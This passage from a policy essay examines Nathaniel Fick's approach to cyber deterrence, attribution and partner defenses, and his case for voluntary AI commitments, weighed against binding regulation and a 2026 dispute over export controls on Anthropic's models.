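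In practice American officials have mixed the two approaches. Cyber Command sends "hunt forward" teams to search for intruders in the networks of partners who invite them, which is close to what Goldman wants. Fick told the defense reporters that almost every country he had visited wanted a team. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the think tank FDD, praised this kind of continuous engagement at *Safety in Numbers*, FDD's July 2023 event with Fick. He also said that deterrence works above some threshold, because Russia had malware inside American systems and had not activated it, but he thought the threshold was much too high. His view seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. Threats probably help prevent the worst attacks and do little about routine theft.

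### Attribution and the UN norms

Fick put attribution first because a government can't punish a cyberattack without publicly stating which state or group carried it out. He told the Council that attribution had become much easier technically but was still politically difficult. Below the level of armed force, governments rely heavily on courts, which need a defendant and evidence that can withstand challenge. Fick wanted allies to be bolder about naming attackers. In June 2024, his bureau brought 22 countries and the European Union together for two days on deterrence and joint responses, according to the U.S. State Department's *Discussions on Deterring Malicious Cyber Activity and the UN Framework* (2024).

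A joint accusation is harder to dismiss as one country's politics, but it is still only an accusation. The Chinese indictments suggest that naming hackers without punishing them further can make them more careful.

Governments also need a standard to cite when they accuse one another of misconduct in cyberspace. Fick used the UN norms framework, a set of non-binding rules for state behavior in cyberspace that all UN member states have endorsed. At the Council, Nye asked him whether such norms still had a place on a fragmented internet, since the ones UN experts produced in 2015 seemed to have fallen "by the wayside."

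Fick called the framework the product of twenty years of thankless diplomacy. It applies existing international law to cyberspace, sets out voluntary norms and adds measures to build trust and avoid accidental escalation. He challenged the audience to name another meaningful subject on which every UN member would agree. He and Nye had both served on a task force whose report was published by the Council on Foreign Relations (2022), and he cited its view that allies care more about American norms than adversaries do. He thought the norms still gave the United States moral authority to build on.

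A month later he told the defense reporters more bluntly that adversaries "tend not to care very much about our norms", even when they have endorsed them. At the same breakfast a correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, asked about a cyber arms control treaty. Fick said the United States would rather extend existing law than write new treaties for the digital world. He thought Russia and China wanted to start afresh so that they could replace existing human rights law.

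The unanimity is less impressive than Fick made it sound, because states can easily endorse rules that nobody can enforce. *From Reaction to Action* (2020), a longer version of Goldman's case, raises a harder problem: the American approach lets adversaries set the norms that matter, through what they do and what others tolerate. Fick more or less agreed by 2024, when he told CyberScoop that Russia and China were testing the limits and that the United States had to "enforce the norms." His answer to Nye therefore depends on his argument about deterrence, because the framework usefully gives allies agreed grounds for a joint accusation, but someone still has to punish violations.

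### Ukraine and Albania

Fick's best evidence that attacks can fail came from Ukraine, and he told the same story at all three events in 2023. In the last weeks before Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government moved most of its systems to the cloud so it could keep serving citizens after missiles destroyed its communications towers. Satellite links kept people connected. Software companies and governments shared information quickly enough to patch programs before Russian attacks could do much damage. (He told the Council that this covered "hundreds of millions of machines in Ukraine", which must be a slip for a country of about 40 million people.) He said the Russians attacked a great deal but generally failed.

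This supports one half of Fick's definition of deterrence, making attacks likely to fail, but is little evidence for the other, threats. Better defenses did not persuade Russia to stop trying. Fick's example for threats came from early in the war, when Russian hackers disabled the Viasat satellite network and the damage spread outside Ukraine. No similar attack followed, and Fick credited NATO's promise of collective defense, which he compared to a circuit breaker. He may be right, but Russia may never have intended the damage abroad.

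Work on the defenses had also begun well before the final weeks. Montgomery said at the FDD event that Ukraine had received about $48 million in American cyber aid over three years before the invasion, and roughly $30 million from Europe. He doubted that all the lessons would apply to Taiwan, where equipment would have to be in place before any fighting began and technology companies with business in China might hesitate to help. Fick was more optimistic about applying the lessons elsewhere, but he expected Ukraine to end the war with one of the most capable cyber forces in history and worried about what its members would do next.

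Albania was a peacetime test. In the summer of 2022, Iranian hackers knocked out the online portal where Albanians paid taxes and got driver's licenses. The United States had spent years urging countries to put such services online. Fick told the defense reporters that Iran was retaliating against Albania for taking in the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. He went to Tirana with Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, and they stood in the main square to remind Iran that Albania belongs to NATO. The United States also provided $25 million in aid, and private companies helped restore the portal.

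The aid had visible results, but the warning's effect is harder to judge because Fick did not say that Iran had changed its behavior. A visit to a square is a fairly weak signal unless Iran already expects action to follow.

### The case for building partners' defenses

At FDD, Fick used these cases to argue for more aid. His central idea was that "risk federates", meaning that an intruder can use a weak network to get into a stronger one connected to it. Aid programs usually favor poor countries, but a fairly rich NATO member with weak defenses can endanger the whole alliance. Fick wanted looser income limits so that such a country could get help.

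The slow aid Fick had complained about to the defense reporters had taken six to nine months to arrive in some recent cases. But he said most of the solutions were "people, process and technology in that order," and that money and equipment were not the main things partners lacked. American agencies already had plans for protecting banks or railways that other governments could adapt. American officials could also help partners bargain with vendors, since a small country might negotiate such a contract only once. He estimated that a $25 million aid package could provide $50 million or $75 million of value, though he didn't explain how he reached those figures.

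Fick's security work is connected to his case for trusted infrastructure. He said that a country with secure software on an untrusted network has only made sure that its data arrives in Beijing intact. Some governments also fear a retaliatory cyberattack if they reject a Chinese vendor, so they need good defenses before they can choose freely. That need is a better argument for aid than generosity alone, and it explains why Fick cared about Costa Rica's security as well as its 5G network.

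FDD's experts also wanted the United States to start advising some partners on offensive operations. They pointed out that Ukraine, which had no offensive cyber force, had turned to volunteer hackers who might escalate the war by accident. Fick said many governments asked him for offensive training. He called it "top of the pyramid", something to discuss only once a country had solid defenses and had shown that it followed the UN norms.

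### China's intrusions

China is the hardest case for Fick's approach, because it is too strong to punish casually and too important to ignore. In his January 2025 exit interview with WIRED, he worried that Beijing was "mis-pricing" the risk of its intrusions and might not fully control its own hackers. A clear warning can lead a government to correct its estimate of the likely response, but a government that doesn't control its hackers may still be unable to act on the warning.

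Readers did not know then that Fick had recently discussed the subject with Chinese officials. He had led the American side at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, according to CPO Magazine's *WSJ: China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyber Attacks in Secret Meeting*, which summarized an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The main subject was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had established access to American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Journal called his remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025). Most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

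The account relies on unnamed officials. If it is accurate, it counts somewhat against the idea that Beijing had lost control, at least of this campaign, since a diplomat was treating it as a tool of policy. It fits better with the fear that one side will misjudge how the other sees its actions. China seems to have been practicing deterrence of its own, by showing Washington the damage a war over Taiwan might do inside the United States, while American officials saw an unacceptable provocation. They took a milder view of Salt Typhoon, which had spied on calls and messages through American telecom companies. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* compared Salt Typhoon to the United States' own espionage.

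Fick told the defense reporters in 2023 that he kept a channel open to both Moscow and Beijing because diplomacy matters most when it is hardest. On To Catch a Thief in 2025, he added that such diplomacy needs a willing counterpart. The Geneva meeting suggests that a counterpart may be willing to talk but have no intention of stopping.

In November 2025, Fick told an audience at his old college that China was running a concerted campaign with three aims. Dartmouth's *Nathaniel Fick ’99 Discusses Cyber Threats, Military Career* lists them as stealing intellectual property, collecting personal data to "build a social graph of Americans", and planting access in infrastructure for destructive use in a crisis. The same threat is unlikely to work against all three. Washington can hardly expect to deter spying that it also does, and stealing intellectual property has been profitable for decades.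 Deterrence is most likely to work against the use of planted access, because that would probably mean war, but the hackers would still be inside the systems.

Intrusions and accusations have continued since Fick left office. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and twelve other countries jointly tied activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon to three Chinese companies, the kind of collective attribution he had wanted. In February 2026, Anny Vu of the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats called for "imposing real costs" on attackers and disrupting them proactively, as The Record's *US needs to impose ‘real costs’ on bad actors* (2026) reported. Her first proposal resembles Fick's position, and her second resembles Goldman's.

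## How he would govern AI

Fick wanted the United States to put some limits on AI without slowing it down much. On Tools and Weapons in January 2024, he told Brad Smith that guardrails were important, but that keeping the benefits of the American innovation economy was "the most essential thing." He called innovation the "North Star" and said that was why the government had started with the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He also said Washington would not be quite as "laissez-faire" as it had been with earlier technologies, since even close allies had not always agreed with that approach.

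Fick took a middle position on regulation. He said a techno-libertarian message would never hold a coalition together, but that heavy regulation had more or less guaranteed weak growth in other parts of the world. He also admitted that a dozen years in the software business had shaped his view.

His ranking depends on a premise he also uses to argue for tech diplomacy, that economic and military strength are increasingly "downstream" of a country's ability to innovate. If that is true, a rule that delays new technology reduces a country's growth now and its security later, so it must prevent a lot of harm to be worth having. Fick thought the stakes were even higher with AI. He told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023 that, unlike a great firewall, a capable AI system helps build a more capable one. An early lead therefore compounds, and a country that falls behind may never catch up.

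This is his best argument against slowing down, but he recognized that it also supports making rules early. He said at the same breakfast that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, so the United States needed norms it would be willing to live by once everyone had the technology. He had made the same case about drones around 2010, when he thought the country had a monopoly on them.

His evidence about growth is weaker, because Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides regulation. In VOA's *US Works With Artificial Intelligence Companies to Mitigate Risks*, in the summer of 2023, Fick himself credited the American lead in AI to foundational research, immigration policy and taxes as well as light regulation. A government could tighten its safety rules without changing its approach to research, immigration or taxes.

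### The voluntary commitments

Seven companies made eight promises in July 2023. Fick sorted them into three groups, which Owen, in *US Ambassador Fick Discusses Tech Diplomacy and Global Challenges*, described in some detail:

- **Security:** protecting the models, letting outsiders test them and disclosing the results.
- **Safety:** red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave before the public gets it.
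- **Trust:** labels or watermarks that show when AI made a piece of content. Fick conceded that people can fake these marks and that the public would have to learn to look for them.

He then tried to spread the voluntary commitments abroad. At the G7 meeting in Kyoto in October 2023, he argued for a light regime of such commitments and existing domestic law. In *Statement for the Record*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that November, Fick (2023) said that the code of conduct the G7 released soon after the meeting drew heavily on the American commitments. He added that President Biden's executive order on AI was the next step after the commitments, and that the president wanted to work with Congress on bipartisan legislation. So at that point "voluntary first" meant that legislation was supposed to follow.

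Earlier in 2023 he had sounded more urgent. At the Hudson Institute in June, he said the United States had less than a year to set up regulation or some other form of governance for generative AI, according to The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*. "If this is 1945, we don't have until 1957," he said. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, was founded in 1957.

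Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law while Fick was in office. In August 2024 he told The Washington Times (2024) that Western countries had an "emerging consensus" on governing AI, though nothing final. He put more weight on speed than on holding rivals back, and said that nobody wins a race in a sustained way by "kneecapping your opponent." He accepted that some limits, such as export controls, would be necessary. Countering a rival at the frontier meant restricting at least one of talent, data or computing power. But he wondered how long such limits could work when smart people live everywhere.

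In the same interview he warned of a "massive and well-funded backlash" from developing countries if they did not quickly get fair access to AI. The State Department planned to meet with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the UN to discuss uncontroversial uses such as weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. The administration was relying on these companies to spread AI widely while keeping the most advanced systems away from hostile governments, even though they had made only voluntary promises.

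In November 2025 he again recommended voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, according to Dartmouth's account of his talk there. He also called for a robust industrial policy and said the country "cannot win a global technology competition" without a steady stream of immigrants. He had raised similar ideas before, with less emphasis. He praised American immigration policy to VOA in 2023, and in his Senate testimony he described his mission as taking the administration's "modern industrial and innovation strategy" abroad. Neither published account of the Dartmouth talk mentions him calling for the legislation that he had told senators would follow.

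The additions fit his reasoning. If talent is one of three inputs to advanced AI, a country that turns away foreign engineers restricts its own supply. Industrial policy follows from his story about Huawei, in which the side with the subsidies won. It could also help with safety, because a government that pays for technology can attach conditions. Fick came close to saying so in 2023, when he told VOA that the government's partnership with companies on safe models "could certainly include financial partnership."

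### Severe risks

Interviewers repeatedly asked Fick about the worst AI could do. Ravi Agrawal of Foreign Policy asked how the United States could begin to regulate AI when the people building it had warned that it could end humanity. VOA asked whether AI models could help develop bioweapons or wipe out humanity. Fick told VOA that in life and in financial markets, "risk and return really are correlated." He said AI's promise was huge and its risks were significant, so governments and companies should put up guardrails while staying focused on innovation.

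The comparison with markets doesn't work here. Risky assets tend to pay more because investors wouldn't buy them otherwise, and a shareholder can lose only the money he put in. People who would die in an AI catastrophe have not agreed to the bet, and nobody pays them extra for it. The large possible benefit is a reason to want AI, but it doesn't make extinction an acceptable loss.

At Hudson, he said his most practical near-term worry was disinformation, especially in the coming presidential election. The Record wrote that he worried "much more deeply" about lethal uses of AI in autonomous weapons and biotechnology, and to some extent in cybersecurity. He thought Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were capable and trustworthy, but he feared a "fifth model" that came from a less trustworthy company or that anyone could download.

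His remedy does not fully address this fear, because voluntary commitments cover only the companies that sign them. The fifth company is the least likely to sign, and if it did, the government would have no penalty to threaten it with. Senator James Risch raised a similar problem at the November 2023 hearing, asking whether anyone believed that China or Russia would voluntarily follow norms against their own interest. Fick said the State Department was "not naive" about that, according to The Washington Times (2023). He also told the senators that controlling access to these technologies was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible." If impoverished North Korea could build nuclear weapons under sanctions, he said, sophisticated software would be a lot easier.

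Fick thought the best protection was to stay ahead in AI. This works reasonably well against a rival state, which may hold back if it expects to lose, but less well against a terrorist with a downloaded model, who doesn't need the best system. Defense is part of the answer. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that Fick told the Hudson audience he was excited about using AI to write better software and bring the "bug rate" down. Fewer bugs would protect everyone, including people who never joined any agreement.

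Fick spoke mostly about the risks of what people might do with AI, and much less about systems escaping human control. When an audience member at Dartmouth asked about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, he responded that he was uneasy about the unchecked power of technology companies, The Dartmouth reported. Others in the Biden administration took a broader view. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, lists existential risk as one of four categories of AI issues, alongside security, economics and society, in an interview rebroadcast by the podcast 80,000 Hours.

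### Discounting extreme claims

On Tools and Weapons, Smith asked him what people were getting wrong about AI, since some said it would save the planet and others said it would kill everyone. Fick said that good days are never as good as they seem and bad days never as bad, so listeners should "shave off the highs and the lows" from both champions and critics. They should also discount people who are talking their own book, a financial phrase for promoting whatever makes the speaker money. That would remove the utopian and dire claims and leave "a more reasonable space."

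This is good advice for someone who has to read AI news every morning, but it fails as a test of truth. Its first rule excludes claims that are extreme compared with the others, regardless of the evidence, so it would exclude the truth if the truth lay near one end.

Fick's own history of telecommunications shows how his rule of discounting extreme predictions can fail. He says that in 1993 the Western lead in wireless equipment felt unassailable. A warning then that a Chinese company would take most of it away would have sounded dire, and a listener following Fick's rule would have dismissed it. The rule would also discount his own statement to the defense reporters that AI was "going to change everything."

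The rule is especially risky for rare disasters. Suppose nine advisers expect a new technology to cause one unit of harm and a tenth expects a thousand. Their average estimate is about 101, but it falls to 1 without the tenth adviser. But any crank can raise an average by naming a bigger number, so the only solution is to examine the tenth adviser's reasons.

The second rule is better if people use it to decide which claims to check harder, not which to disbelieve, since a person with a financial interest can still be right. Many of the direst claims also come from people whose interests are hard to determine. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* describes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and public figures, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI executives have given similar warnings.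 An executive who calls his product dangerous may be advertising its power, hoping for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or telling the truth even though it hurts him. The rule doesn't help people distinguish these motives, and it doesn't apply to signers who have no product to sell.

Under the rule, Fick's advice on industrial policy and light regulation has lost the most credibility since he joined Cerberus, because a technology investor could gain from both. His complaint that technology companies aren't accountable has lost little.

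### The case for binding rules

Fick's main opponent in Kyoto was Věra Jourová, the European Commission's top technology official. In *Inside global battle for AI*, a Politico investigation, Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues (2024) described the two holding rival meetings with ministers and executives. Jourová was promoting the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the first attempt at a binding law on AI. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and makes companies disclose more about how they build their products. Two people who met Fick said he criticized the law for burdening businesses. A Western diplomat understood his message to be that Washington "wasn't going to let Brussels get its way."

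Jourová argued that only Europe could supply the necessary rigor, because it could impose very large fines. The strongest version of her case is that voluntary promises let a company decide what to promise, judge whether it has complied, and withdraw when complying becomes expensive. A law would give those decisions to elected governments and courts, and would also bind companies that would never have volunteered. This would close the gap around the fifth model, at least for companies that want to sell in Europe, and supply the accountability whose absence bothered Fick at Dartmouth.

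His side was less united on this than the Kyoto meetings suggest. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reported that Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of holding technology companies accountable, including through legislation, in a speech at the US Embassy in November 2023, around the time of the British AI summit at Bletchley Park.

AI safety advocates go further than Jourová, because they think companies could build something that kills everyone. In *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, Wasil (2023) argued that experts might avoid catastrophe if they had enough time, patience and caution, but that voluntary commitments can't provide these during a race. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called such commitments "inappropriate and insufficient" and proposed a multinational consortium to oversee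 advanced AI and a global cap on computing power. Both men worked for Control AI, a campaign group, so the "own book" rule applies to them too. But their argument doesn't assume bad intentions. A careful company that pauses loses customers and staff to a less careful one, so even people who fear the technology keep building it.

They had some evidence by mid-2023. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later, the institute wrote in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* that competition had only intensified, even though most leading developers explicitly agreed that AI could pose an existential risk.

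Anderljung and Korinek (2024) took a middle position in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in the same month as Fick's interview with Smith. They called for strong oversight and reporting requirements for only the most advanced systems. This would leave most of the innovation economy alone, and Fick's premise does not seem to rule it out.

### Whether promises hold under competition

Most of the disagreement is about whether companies keep voluntary promises when a rival might gain by breaking them. Fick's policy assumes that they mostly do, at least for long enough to write better rules. Csernatoni (2024), in *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI*, thought that competition among states and companies was threatening responsible practice.

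The best official argument for Fick's side came in a Commerce Department speech late in the Biden administration: "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption." If customers prefer safe products, competition helps enforce companies' promises. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. But the trust argument applies only to safety that customers can see and want to pay for. By the same logic, companies will keep promises that are cheap or good for sales and neglect expensive ones that customers can't see.

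*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and most companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they don't describe in public, but a promise that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to keep its own.

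In April 2026, Anthropic held back the full release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to a small group instead. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Hill that officials were realizing they would have to get involved. *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a comparable model within days, so Anthropic could not keep the capability from arriving elsewhere. This supports the advocates' main point, though it also shows that a company under heavy competition can act responsibly without a law, even at a cost to itself.

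By June Anthropic was selling the public Fable 5, a guarded version of a newer model. Lawfare explained that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable's guardrails sent questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

The Trump administration also preferred voluntary arrangements at first. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't readily separate those users from the rest, so it cut off all its customers.

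The department lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* called these "the terms of the surrender." As written, they look much like the 2023 commitments, but Anthropic accepted them while the government was keeping Anthropic's two best models off the market.

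Critics objected to the method for several reasons. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, helped organize a letter that called models of this class good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as he told Hendrix in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that such controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while software elsewhere stayed vulnerable. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, thought the United States was damaging its own credibility. That damage directly affects Fick's diplomacy, since a government choosing between American and Chinese technology had just watched Washington shut off foreigners' access to American technology overnight.

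The episode weakens the case for the voluntary approach, and it doesn't much help the case for binding rules either. Without a statute, the government had no agreed test for a dangerous model and no moderate penalty, so when it lost confidence in a company's safeguards, it used a tool that affected every customer. Under a law with clear duties, Anthropic would have known in advance what it had to do. But the June controls were binding too, and they show that binding rules can be crude and sudden if officials improvise them in a crisis.

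Two states have passed more modest laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These laws require some of what companies had promised to do. They also address the weakness Wang and colleagues found: outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises.

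The state laws also provide a small test of Fick's fear that regulation kills innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI both released powerful new models in the months after California's law took effect, so disclosure rules don't seem to have slowed them much. Bans or limits on computing power could have a larger effect, but the state laws provide little evidence about that.

Federal officials still talk about governing AI much as Fick did. On October 1, 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against regulating AI too heavily and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic.
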